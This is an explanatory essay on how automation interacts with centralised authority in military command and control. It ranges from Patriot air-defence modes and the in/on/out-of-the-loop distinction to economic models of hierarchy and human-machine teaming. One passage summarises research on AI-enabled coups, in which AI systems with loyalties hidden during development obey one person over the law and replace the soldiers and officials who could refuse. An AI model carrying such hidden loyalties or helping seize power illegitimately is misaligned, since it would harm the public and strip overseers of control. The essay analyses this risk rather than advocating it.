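# Automation and centralisation in military command and control

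## What is automated in command and control, and what centralisation means

Command and control (C2) is the work of directing armed forces: finding out what is happening, deciding what to do about it, and getting orders to the units that will act. Armed forces have automated parts of this work since the 1950s, when the United States began building SAGE, a network of air-defence computers. The designers of every such system have to decide how much of the work to automate, and whether senior headquarters or the units closest to the enemy make the decisions. People who argue about military automation often treat these two questions as one, which causes much of the confusion in the subject.

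### Command, control, echelons and staffs

Command is the authority to direct a force, and control is the set of processes by which a commander steers and monitors it. National doctrines draw the line between them in slightly different places. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) treats both as kinds of authority, one to lead an organisation and the other to employ its forces on a mission. Australian doctrine, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), places decision-making, leadership and accountability under command and gives control the narrow role of ensuring that subordinates implement orders. The U.S. Army's *Air and Missile Defense Operations* (2020) lists the elements of control as direction, feedback, information and communications. Most of what computers have taken over falls under these four elements. Responsibility is harder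 to hand over, because under the same Army doctrine commanders may delegate their authority but remain answerable for what their subordinates do with it.

Armies arrange their commanders in levels, or echelons. In American ground-based air defence, these run from a team or platoon through the battery, battalion and brigade to a command for the whole theatre of war. At larger headquarters, a staff of officers gathers information, prepares plans and writes orders for the commander. Formally, the staff advises and the commander decides, but if the commander sees only the two plans the staff thought worth presenting, the staff has already made part of the decision. Software that does the staff's work can also end up making part of the decision in this way.

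### One engagement, from detection to order

Air defence shows the steps clearly because they follow one another within minutes or seconds. In the American Patriot surface-to-air missile system, for example, a battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with two operator consoles. The battalion has a similar van, from which its crew coordinates several batteries. Suppose a jet is flying towards an airfield that one battery defends.

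The battery first collects data. Its radar searches its sector, detects the jet and sends it an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft can answer. Other radars may also send reports by data link. The battery's computer then processes the data, turning the radar returns into a track with a position and a height and helping to establish whether the aircraft is friendly, hostile or unknown. Next, it works out which tracks are threatening. The Army calls this stage threat evaluation and weapons assignment, which means estimating what the attacker is aiming at and when it will arrive, and matching it with a launcher that can reach it.

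The computer displays the results as symbols on a screen, including the points where a missile could intercept. It also recommends the order in which the battery should engage the hostile tracks. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), the system then either carries out the engagement by itself or waits for the operator's command, depending on the mode the crew has chosen. The computer transmits turning instructions and the launch command to the launcher, and the radar guides the missile. The crew or the system then judges whether the shot succeeded and whether to fire again.

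Machines can do all six jobs, and Patriot's machines did most of them decades ago. Each job can be automated separately. An earlier U.S. Army manual for Patriot lists two settings for engagement, automatic and semiautomatic, and two for identification, automatic and manual. A crew could therefore leave identification to the computer and keep the firing decision for itself. *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber*, teaching material from the U.S. Air Force Academy, divides the sequence into eight steps, only one of which is the decision to engage. The other steps shape that decision. An operator who fires in semiautomatic mode is choosing from a list that the computer has drawn up, using identities that the computer may have assigned.

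The same jobs exist in slower kinds of warfare. A corps staff planning an attack three days ahead also collects, processes and displays information, though it works from intelligence reports where Patriot uses radar returns. It then recommends a course of action, which is a candidate plan for achieving the commander's aim. But an air-defence computer handles a few kinds of object moving through fairly empty space, while a land battle involves far more that is hard to measure. Success in automating air defence is therefore weak evidence that automation will work for land battles.

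### Where information goes, who decides, who acts

Centralisation is the degree to which higher echelons hold the right to decide. It is easily confused with where information is brought together and with the distance between the decision-maker and the people who carry out the decision.

*Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) helps distinguish automation from centralisation by describing a "battle network" with five parts: sensors that collect information, communicators that relay it, processors that analyse it, a decider that picks a course of action, and effectors that execute it. In a tank, all five are inside one hull. The crew spots the target, the gunner and computer work out the shot, the vehicle commander decides, and the gun fires. When the five parts are spread across a theatre, they can be almost anywhere. The radar may be on a ship and the launcher in a desert, while the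 officer who authorises the shot is at an air base in a third country.

Air defence has formal terms for the level at which engagements are authorised. Under what the U.S. Army calls centralised control, a battery needs a higher echelon's permission for each engagement. Under decentralised control, the battery may engage on its own while the higher echelon monitors and intervenes only by exception, for instance to stop two batteries firing at the same aircraft or to protect a friendly one. The two modes differ in who authorises an engagement, but both can use the same radars and data links and give headquarters the same picture. A third mode, autonomous operations, applies when a unit has lost all communication with its headquarters. "Autonomous" here refers to a cut-off commander who now carries the whole responsibility, not to unmanned machines.

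Different decisions within one engagement can also be made at different echelons. The highest headquarters able to manage the battle normally keeps the authority to declare a track hostile, but may delegate the authority to fire on it. Commanders can set authority at one level for ballistic missiles and at another for helicopters. For small drones and incoming rockets, the authority to fire usually rests at the lowest level, with the crews of short-range weapons, because the target would arrive before an answer came down the chain of command. So the terms "centralised" and "decentralised" rarely describe a whole air-defence force, and fit better when applied to a particular decision about a particular kind of target.

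Execution is the least informative of the three, because subordinates carry out orders in every army, however rigid. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* makes this point against "centralised planning and decentralised execution", a common shorthand in Western forces. If superiors delegate only execution, the phrase describes Russian practice equally well. The U.S. Air Force has a more useful measure, which grades what it calls distributed control by how many echelons below the theatre commander have the authority to plan, direct and assess operations for themselves.

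### Mission command and detailed orders

Mission command is a doctrine in which superiors state the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act. Its opposite is detailed command, in which superiors also prescribe the actions. Under mission command, a battalion commander might be ordered to keep a bridge usable until the brigade has crossed, and not to fire on the town beside it. A detailed order for the same task would name the companies, their positions and the hour at which each should move. If the enemy turns up at a different bridge, a commander who was told the aim knows enough to adapt, while one who was given only the detailed order has to ask for new instructions or keep following the old ones.

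The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, where it acquired the name *Auftragstaktik*. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recounts one technical explanation for its rise, that armies had come to move too fast and over too much ground for one headquarters to direct the fighting. This history matters for automation because faster communication weakens the case for delegating if slow communication was the only reason for it, but not if subordinates also understand their own situation better than a distant headquarters can.

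Mission command is one way of exercising command and control, and Stenson and Crisco describe it as such in the U.S. Army's account of its 2019 doctrine. It requires that subordinates have latitude as well as the authority to decide. The commander of a Patriot battery under decentralised control can decide to fire but has little latitude, because dense rules define what counts as hostile and what the battery may shoot at. The U.S. Air Force draws a similar distinction when it criticises recent operations in which superiors delegated through "if this, then you can do that" agreements. Such rules do move decisions to lower levels, but they are also the kind of instruction that a programmer can most easily write into a machine.

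### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a machine's share of a decision refer to a loop. A person is in the loop if the machine needs that person's approval for each action, on the loop if the machine acts unless someone stops it, and out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Patriot's semiautomatic mode puts the operator in the loop for firing, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. In automatic mode the crew can still block a launch against a chosen target, or order "hold fire", which also destroys a missile already in flight.

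A crew on the loop can veto a shot, but this protects much less when the crew has only seconds to examine a track than when it has several minutes. The U.S. Army advised Patriot crews to fight ballistic missiles in the automatic mode because operators have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a missile.

A single label for the loop also describes only the firing decision and leaves out everything that led up to it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer sets the level of automation for each function separately, using a ten-point scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one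 option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides and acts, ignoring the person.

On this scale, Patriot in semiautomatic mode would score high for acquisition, analysis and action, and about 5 for decision. Switching to automatic mode raises the decision score to about 6 and leaves the others unchanged. Switching identification to manual lowers the analysis score but need not affect the firing decision. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that the levels should be chosen carefully because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. An operator who used to track aircraft now supervises a machine that tracks them, which requires different skills.

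### Two separate questions

The degree of automation and the echelon in control are separate choices, and Patriot's designers gave them separate controls. One button on the operator's console selects automatic or semiautomatic engagement. Other buttons select the method of control, which sets the battery's relation to higher headquarters. Together, the two choices give four possible arrangements, any of which can apply to the jet approaching the airfield.

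| | The battery holds the right to decide | A higher headquarters holds the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each shot** | The battery's officer studies the track and orders the launch. Battalion watches and can forbid it. | The battery reports the track and waits. An officer at the higher headquarters authorises the shot, and the battery's crew fires. |
| **The machine acts unless a person stops it** | The battery's computer ranks the jet as a threat and launches. The crew at the console can block it. | A computer at headquarters compares tracks from every radar, picks a battery and sends the launch order. An officer at headquarters can block it. |

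The jet, the radar and the missile are the same in all four cells. A general who complains that computers take decisions away from junior officers is worried about centralisation, a move from left to right, while a lawyer who complains that computers take decisions away from people is worried about automation, a move from top to bottom. Either can happen without the other, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

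The bottom right cell is the least familiar, though parts of it exist. An engineer at GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, describes the U.S. Army's newer air-defence command system, IBCS, as selecting the sensors and weapons across the network that best suit an engagement. This automates the matching of weapons to targets above the level of a single battery, but it does not determine who authorises the shot.

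Two things complicate the grid. First, speed links the questions in practice, because a target that leaves no time to ask headquarters may also leave no time to ask the crew. The fastest threats therefore push an air-defence force towards the bottom left. Second, somebody wrote the rules that the machine follows. When a battery's computer fires by itself under criteria set by the theatre commander, the battery formally holds the right to decide, but the commander made much of the decision some days earlier. Whether automation tends to move authority up or down depends heavily on how one counts such cases.

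No one kind of evidence is enough to answer either question. Theorists and designers predict effects without measuring them. Case histories and accident investigations concern single systems in which many things changed at once. Controlled experiments have to leave out most of what makes war difficult. Observers of systems in use see only what armed forces allow them to see. Statements by armed forces and their officers often describe how command ought to work rather than how it does.

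## Theory: why automation can move decisions up or down

Theories about automation and authority tend to start from something commanders are short of, such as time, knowledge, long-range missiles or subordinates willing to obey. Automation eases some of these shortages more than others, so it can move decisions up the chain of command in some cases and down in others. Most of this section is reasoning, and the main statistical test of it uses data from factories.

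### Control time and critical time

In September 1968 two Soviet officers, Major General Anureyev and Colonel Khabarov, lectured at the General Staff Academy on automating the control of troops. They reduced much of their case to one inequality, which survives in English in the CIA's *USSR General Staff Academy Lectures* (1976):

control time + action time ≤ critical time

Control time is the length of the control cycle, in which a headquarters obtains information, processes it, decides, and transmits orders. Action time is the time the forces then need to carry out the orders. Critical time is the period after which an order no longer has its intended result, because the information behind it is out of date.

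The lecturers applied this to a retaliatory nuclear strike. Their newer missiles could launch three minutes after an order, and their older ones needed 20. Subtracting the launch time from the critical time gives the longest control cycle the Soviet leadership could afford, in minutes:

| Soviet missile | Source of warning | Attack by Polaris (from submarines) | Attack by Minuteman (from land) |
|---|---|---|---|
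| Needs 3 minutes to launch | Radar | 12 | 14 |
| Needs 3 minutes to launch | Space system | 17 | 30 |
| Needs 20 minutes to launch | Radar | −5 | −3 |
| Needs 20 minutes to launch | Space system | 0 | 13 |

The critical times follow from the table. If a missile that takes three minutes to launch leaves 14 minutes for control after radar detects a Minuteman attack, the critical time is 17 minutes. A missile that takes 20 minutes to launch then leaves minus 3, which means that the strike comes too late even if the leaders decide instantly. Computers at headquarters can't solve this problem, but a three-minute missile can, because it gains 17 minutes in every case. Earlier warning can too, because it gains 5 minutes against Polaris and 16 against Minuteman. Automating the control cycle changes neither the warning time nor the launch time, so it helps only where those two leave some time for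 control.

### What each approval costs

Every headquarters that has to approve an order lengthens the control cycle. In an invented example, a drone finds an enemy rocket launcher that will stay in place for 25 minutes. A friendly rocket battery needs 8 minutes from the order to the impact, which leaves 17 for control. The battery uses 8 of those to receive the report, identify the target, decide, and pass the order to its launchers. Each higher echelon that has to approve the shot adds 4 minutes if officers send and explain the request by radio, or 1 minute if software fills in the request and shows the same picture the battery has on the approving officer's screen.

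| Highest echelon that must approve | Minutes to spare, by radio | Minutes to spare, with software |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 9 | 9 |
| Brigade | 5 | 8 |
| Division | 1 | 7 |
| Corps | −3 | 6 |

Without the software, a corps commander who insists on approving the shot effectively prevents it, because approval comes too late. With the software, the corps can approve the shot with 6 minutes to spare. This assumes a slightly larger time saving than Anureyev and Khabarov report. In the CIA translation, they say that computers in the Leningrad Military District solved everyday staff problems 3.1 times faster than people did. At that rate, the corps could still approve the shot with about 5 minutes to spare.

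The number of extra approvals that fit is the battery's spare time divided by the delay per approval. Automation shortens the delay, but the enemy can reduce the spare time by moving sooner. If the launcher's crew learn to drive off after 17 minutes, the battery has 1 minute to spare, which even with the software is only enough for the brigade's approval. If they learn to leave after 15, the battery misses them unless it automates some of its own work. So faster command systems move authority upwards only if they speed up more than the targets do. A commander can also use the saved minutes to let the battery's crew look at the target for longer, instead of adding approvals or firing sooner.

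The sum is crude in two ways, with opposite effects. If brigade, division and corps all look at the request at once, only the slowest of them determines the delay, so centralisation adds even less delay than calculated. But the corps has many batteries, and if 20 requests arrive together and one officer spends a minute on each, the last battery waits 20 minutes. Central approval is therefore likely to fail on the busiest day.

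Much of a commander's work does not depend on deciding quickly. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, observes that a unit's journey takes the same time however quickly the commander ordered it, so the order has to come at the right moment. When a staff has three days to plan, every echelon has time to make the decision, so the choice between them should depend on which knows enough to make it.

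### Knowing and asking

The economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that hierarchies exist to reduce how much people have to learn. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) sets out a simpler version of the theory and tests it on manufacturers. In the model, workers meet many kinds of problem, some common and some rare. A worker can learn to solve a given kind, at a cost *a*, or ask a manager, which takes an amount *h* of the manager's time each time. Total costs are lowest when workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up.

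Where should the line fall? Let *z* be the share of kinds of problem that workers learn, counting from the most common, let *f(z)* be how often the problem at the line occurs, and let *M* be the cost of a manager. Costs are lowest where learning one more kind of problem costs exactly as much as asking about it:

*a* = *h* × *f(z)* × *M*

Because *f(z)* falls as problems get rarer, making it easier to ask (a lower *h*) moves the line down, so workers learn less and refer more. Making it easier to learn (a lower *a*) moves the line up. In a made-up example where *f(z)* is 2(1 − *z*), *M* is 1, *a* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.4, workers learn the most common 75 per cent of problem types and refer about 6 per cent of their cases. If *h* halves, they learn only 50 per cent and refer a quarter of their cases. If *a* halves instead, they learn 87.5 per cent and refer fewer than 2 per cent. If both halve,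 they again learn 75 per cent.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador could make decisions even on war and peace, because consulting the capital took so long. Faster communication made the job closer to a spokesman's. Over the same period, nurses gained authority because easier access to medical information lets them diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor.

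For the test, interviewers telephoned plant managers in 2006, and the researchers matched the answers to commercial records of each firm's software. The main sample covers 950 firms in the United States and seven European countries. The interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without head office's permission, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The researchers combined the four answers into one autonomy score. To measure information technology, they looked at enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that joins a company's records of stock, orders, machines and staff in one database. To measure communication technology, they looked at the leased data lines that carry a company's intranet between sites.

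Plant managers' autonomy scores were 0.192 standard deviations higher in firms with ERP and 0.188 standard deviations lower in firms with intranets. Each estimate is a little over twice its standard error, so the direction of each effect is reasonably certain but its size is not. Factory workers had more autonomy in firms that used design and manufacturing software. The estimated effect of intranets on workers' autonomy was negative, as the theory predicts, but too imprecise to be strong evidence.

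Firms choose their own software, and those that already trust their plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP. The researchers therefore used instruments, which are factors that influence the purchase but should have no other link to autonomy. For ERP they used distance from Walldorf, the German home of the market leader SAP, because nearby firms adopted such systems more often. For intranets they used the national price of leased lines, weighted by how heavily each industry relies on them. The estimates kept their signs but grew to 1.876 for ERP and −2.771 for intranets, roughly ten and fifteen times the originals. It is hard to believe that one software system shifts a manager's autonomy by almost two standard deviations. The ERP estimate also rests on only 165 observations, and the researchers concede that their instruments are weaker than they would like.

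The better evidence is that one technology decentralised the firm while the other centralised it. Two rival theories do not easily explain this difference. If the technologies mattered mainly because they help plants coordinate with one another, both should have decentralised the firm. If they mattered mainly because they inform head office, both should have centralised it. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this research, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that other studies support the same conclusion, though they describe the empirical side of the field as still young.

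### From factories to armies

A tablet that identifies an enemy vehicle for a company commander should move decisions down, because the commander can more easily find out what is there, while a video link to brigade should move them up, because it makes asking brigade easier.

Most battlefield networks can push decisions both down and up. Blue force tracking, for example, shows every friendly unit's position on a screen. Watling argues that it strengthens mission command, because soldiers who can see where their neighbours are can cover a gap or exploit an opening without waiting to be told. He also warns that the same data gives senior officers enough detail to start correcting their subordinates, which slows and confuses them. Bloom and colleagues had a similar problem with computers, which make it easier both to find an answer and to ask someone else for one. They found no clear link between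 computers per employee and autonomy. Watling recommends networks that pass data directly between neighbouring units, whereas older ones send it up to a headquarters and down again. He also recommends that commanders restrain themselves. RUSI's summary of his report calls it potentially disastrous for operational commanders to be drawn into tactical activity that they can now see and direct.

A second difficulty is that the model has no term for losing communications. In war a link can fail within a minute, and a commander has to train subordinates before knowing whether they will be able to ask for help. This risk is easy to add to the model. Return to the case where better communications had cut *h*, the cost of asking, to 0.2 and workers learned only half the kinds of problem. Suppose that the link is down a tenth of the time, and that a question nobody answers costs ten times as much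 as an ordinary one. The expected cost of asking rises to 0.38, almost what it was before communications improved, and the share of problems worth learning climbs back to 74 per cent. A fairly small risk of losing contact can therefore cancel most of the centralising effect of good communications. An army that ignores this risk in peacetime, when the links always work, will train its junior officers to rely on asking.

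Bloom and colleagues also extend their model to full automation, in which a machine takes over the most routine problems. The worker then handles fewer problems, and the manager handles as many as before. Roughly the same happens when a Patriot crew switches to automatic mode, because the crew loses a decision without battalion gaining one. ERP gave plant managers better information and left them to decide, so the finding that information technology decentralises firms is relevant to decision-support systems but of little use for understanding machines that fire by themselves.

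The decisions in the survey were also slow ones about budgets and products, and no enemy was trying to disrupt them. The estimated sizes of the effects do not carry over to armies, but the direction of each probably does, because it depends only on how hard it is to know something compared with asking someone else.

### Scarce weapons and exposed headquarters

In Garicano's model, managers differ from workers only in what they know. A higher headquarters also controls resources that several units want at once. Suppose a force has four long-range missiles and two brigades. The northern brigade can see targets worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and the southern brigade can see targets worth 3, 2 and 1. If each brigade holds two missiles, they destroy targets worth 22 points in total. A headquarters that holds all four missiles and sees both lists of targets destroys 27 points' worth.

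Watling makes this case for what he calls fire control. A unit in contact does not know what is approaching from out of sight and cannot judge how its own emergency compares with a neighbour's, so it will tend to use valuable missiles badly. It also has fewer kinds of sensor to check one detection against another, which means more false alarms at long range. The best strikes may also need several echelons at once. In one of his examples, a brigade fires the missile while the corps uses the division's electronic-warfare equipment to launch a cyber attack on the air defences around the target, which a national intelligence system may have found. He makes an exception for guns assigned to support a particular battalion, where headquarters could clear requests automatically and let them go straight to the guns, but he does not want that to be the normal route.

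Computing demands also favour centralisation, because soldiers can carry only so much battery power and analysing large amounts of data uses a great deal of it. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* adds that a central warehouse of servers can run AI models too large for any one user's machine and makes better use of scarce technical staff. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, told the magazine that someone at a higher level has to coordinate missiles and cyber attacks that converge on one target from thousands of miles apart.

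All of this assumes that the headquarters survives and its orders arrive. In the four-missile example, suppose that centrally held missiles stay on their launchers whenever the link fails. Central control then beats an even split only if orders get through more than 81 per cent of the time (22 divided by 27). The more the brigades' targets differed in value, the lower this threshold would be.

There is good reason to doubt that a large headquarters would reach such a figure against a capable enemy. Kott describes a typical American command post as a bunch of vehicles, antennas and tents, and says that it would last minutes on the front in Ukraine. This is an expert's impression, not a count, but the physical argument behind it is strong, because a hundred people with radios are easy to find and long-range missiles can reach them. Watling notes that brigade headquarters in the Iraq and Afghanistan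 campaigns grew far larger than any an army would have taken into a major war even in the 1980s, and survived because the enemy had little to fire at them. Burying a headquarters protects the people inside but not its communication links, which have to reach aircraft, ships and ground units in the open. The Chinese doctrine of systems destruction warfare calls for attacking these links. Dean Cheng of the U.S. Institute of Peace told Breaking Defense that the attack may also be psychological, since officers who find that every third message has been altered may stop trusting the rest.

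Watling points out the irony that long-range precision weapons create much of the demand for a central headquarters that can fuse data quickly, while the same weapons in enemy hands make that headquarters hard to protect.

### Smaller staffs

The obvious answer is to spread the headquarters across several buildings or even several countries. But officers in a scattered staff can't walk across the room when a cable breaks, so they depend entirely on their network and become vulnerable to jamming. Small teams also have too few people to do the work in the old way. Watling therefore concludes that dispersing a headquarters requires automating much of its staff's work.

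Watling compares this to satellite navigation, which removed the need for a second person in the car with a map. Software could similarly do the labour-intensive work behind a course of action, such as preparing a scheme of manoeuvre based on the terrain and the enemy's strength, while an officer chooses among the options and adjusts the result. He sketches a fire-control headquarters that fits into ten containers and seven further vehicles, hidden in something like a supermarket depot, with its transmitters at the far end of a fibre-optic cable. The software would work only if data from every kind of radio and satellite link reached it in a compatible form, and that openness makes the system easier to hack. RUSI adds that people would mostly supervise these AI tools from "on the loop", without understanding how the tools reach their results, and would have to judge them by their record.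 Watling offers no trial of his design. His reasoning about size and exposure is persuasive, but it is unclear how many officers the software would replace.

Automation in this scheme supports centralisation. The staff is scattered, but the authority to allocate the missiles remains where it was. The same software could also support decentralisation. Sidharth Kaushal, another RUSI researcher, suggested to Breaking Defense that a small forward command post equipped with AI could plan complex operations that today need a large staff. If so, the lack of planners at lower levels, long one reason for sending decisions upwards, would matter much less. Missiles would still be scarce, so the most likely result is that planning moves to lower levels while higher headquarters keep control over the release of scarce weapons.

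In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Clint Hinote, a retired U.S. Air Force general, proposes a way around the dependence on communications links. The senior commander and staff would train command algorithms through thousands of simulations before a war and then install them at subordinate posts. A post that lost contact would still have much more detailed guidance than a written order on what the commander wants, such as which targets come first and how freely to use the best missiles.

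Whether this counts as decentralisation depends on who may change the software. Hinote expects the algorithms to go wrong in places. An enemy might fool them into ignoring important targets, or they might use up the best weapons too fast. He wants subordinates to have the training and tools to correct them during the fight. The right to decide has moved down if a battalion commander may make these corrections freely. But if only the theatre headquarters may make them, the battalion is carrying out decisions made months earlier by people who had not seen the battle. That arrangement would survive jamming very well but adapt badly to surprise.

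### Subordinates who can refuse

Leaders may also keep authority at the top because they fear that subordinates will refuse orders, even when delegating would be more efficient. China is the case Western analysts discuss most. Kevin Pollpeter of the research organisation CNA told Breaking Defense that the Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, not the country, and that the role of its political commissars has if anything grown under Xi Jinping. Kaushal says the Chinese military's own list of its failings includes junior officers who cannot cope with uncertainty. Yet Pollpeter also finds that Chinese writers on military information technology strongly favour pushing authority down to the lowest levels. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND thinks it is too early to say whether the leadership will listen.

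Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the political argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, the units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building did not, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader needs the cooperation of far fewer people. Davidson and his co-authors worry about military systems that obey one person ahead of the law, loyalties hidden in a system during its development, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI. The plotters would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest stayed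 in barracks.

Unlike the other mechanisms, this one can centralise power without changing the regulations or who has the formal right to decide. For example, a president who could always order troops into the capital still has that authority, but automation reduces the number of people who can make the order fail.

How far the argument applies depends on which jobs are automated. If software drafts the plans, gun crews can still refuse to fire, but there are fewer staff officers who would learn of a plot early and might reveal it. The argument applies fully only when machines can use force without a person acting in each case, and no coup is known to have been carried out with such machines.

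Drones still need people to fuel, load and repair them and to run their networks, and those people can walk out. This is a weaker check than soldiers' ability to refuse orders, because a technician who services a drone may not know what it will later be used for, while a soldier facing a crowd knows what the order means. The number of technicians also falls as maintenance becomes more automated.

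Rival forces are a more serious obstacle. If the army, the police and the regional governments each control their own automated systems, no single leader can count on all of them. Delegating control of the machines to many commanders within a force also makes a plot harder, because the plotter has to win them over instead of one person at a single headquarters. A force may still have a good reason to run everything from one headquarters, such as a scarcity of missiles.

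Relying on people to refuse unlawful orders does not always protect the constitution. Officers have led many coups, and soldiers have fired on crowds when told to. Davidson and his co-authors accept that AI could be made safer than human forces in this respect, and want developers and governments to build military systems that obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup. Such a system might refuse an order that a frightened conscript would obey, provided that the leader could not have it reprogrammed. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to its instructions would restore some of the consent that automation had removed, but would slow changes in wartime.

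## Designers' arguments for human-machine teams and for full automation

Designers of control systems had to divide work between people and machines long before economists modelled how firms do it. In 1950 the U.S. Air Navigation Development Board funded ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to advise on future air-traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, storing information for years, recalling the relevant part of it, and reasoning from particular cases to general rules. Machines were faster and more powerful, and were better at routine work, short-term storage, deduction, and doing several things at once. Later designers turned such "Fitts lists"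 into a method, giving each task to whichever did it better. The psychologists had warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would be able to do.

The advice Fitts and colleagues gave about monitoring has held up better because it concerns people. Someone watching for rare events gets bored and inattentive, and a controller who has to take over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing beforehand. They therefore wanted people to do the work and machines to stop them from making dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already did this: people moved the traffic and automatic equipment prevented collisions.

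They also held that decisions belong near the source of the information. Pilots know their fuel and whether ice is forming on the wings, so they should make on-the-spot decisions. Ground controllers know the weather and traffic over a wide area, so they should plan the flow of traffic. Watling's split between a battalion's own guns and centrally held missiles follows similar reasoning.

### Partnership as an interim

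The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together more closely than they would by dividing up tasks. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he complained that the people left in large computerised control systems mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic", a term that also appears in SAGE's full name, Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. History News Network's *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* traces the idea of symbiosis partly to experience with SAGE.

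Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for instance by finding information and plotting graphs. He once took several hours to convert the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but much of a military staff's work is similar.

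In his partnership, the computer would calculate, run simulations and test ideas, while people set the goals and judged the results. People would also handle very improbable situations, which matter because there are so many kinds. If each of a thousand such situations has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in an engagement, about one engagement in ten will contain at least one of them.

Licklider, who made one of the founding arguments for human-machine teams, did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines would eventually dominate thinking, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

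He also observed that people give computers steps to follow but give one another goals. In terms of military doctrine, a computer in 1960 could take only detailed orders, so mission command needed a human subordinate. Language models now accept goals in ordinary words, which removes that particular barrier.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that a designer who distrusts operators still leaves them the parts of an industrial process that the designer could not automate. Operators get the rarest and hardest cases and lose the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators who ran a plant by hand would often arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone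 who has to respond suddenly to an alarm has no such preparation. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first supervisors of automated plants were coping by using skills they had learned running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire.

Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails.

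Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this task impossible, and it is essentially what a Patriot crew has to do when the system is in automatic mode.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Where people must check a computer's decisions, she wanted it to use methods and a pace they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. But she accepted that failures that develop within seconds require an automatic response. If engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her argument therefore counts most heavily against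 designs in which the machine does the work and a person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

### Prediction and judgement

A newer argument for keeping people comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a track is hostile. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which increases demand for judgement because the two are used together, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter.

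In air defence, suppose that a computer gives a probability *p* that an aircraft is hostile. Let *H* be the harm if a hostile aircraft gets through and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly one. Firing is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which means when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *H*). If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through, the crew should fire only above 90 per cent. The computer can estimate *p*, but somebody has to choose *F* and *H*.

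Goldfarb and Lindsay connect this to centralisation. If a commander can set the values in advance for every case, one act of judgement covers thousands of engagements, and authority tends to concentrate at the top. If the values depend on local details, more people have to make judgements and authority spreads downwards. They expect war to be mostly of the second kind, and so expect even junior personnel to need political understanding and the technical skill to adjust the software. Their advice for different tasks depends on the data as well:

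| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automate (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine team (intelligence, planning) | Rely on people (strategy, command) |

The economic argument that cheaper prediction increases the number of judgements has a gap, because more accurate prediction can also make each judgement less likely to affect the outcome. At a probability of 70 per cent, holding fire becomes the right choice once *F* is more than 2.3 times *H*. At 99 per cent, *F* must be more than 99 times *H*, so commanders with quite different values would all fire.

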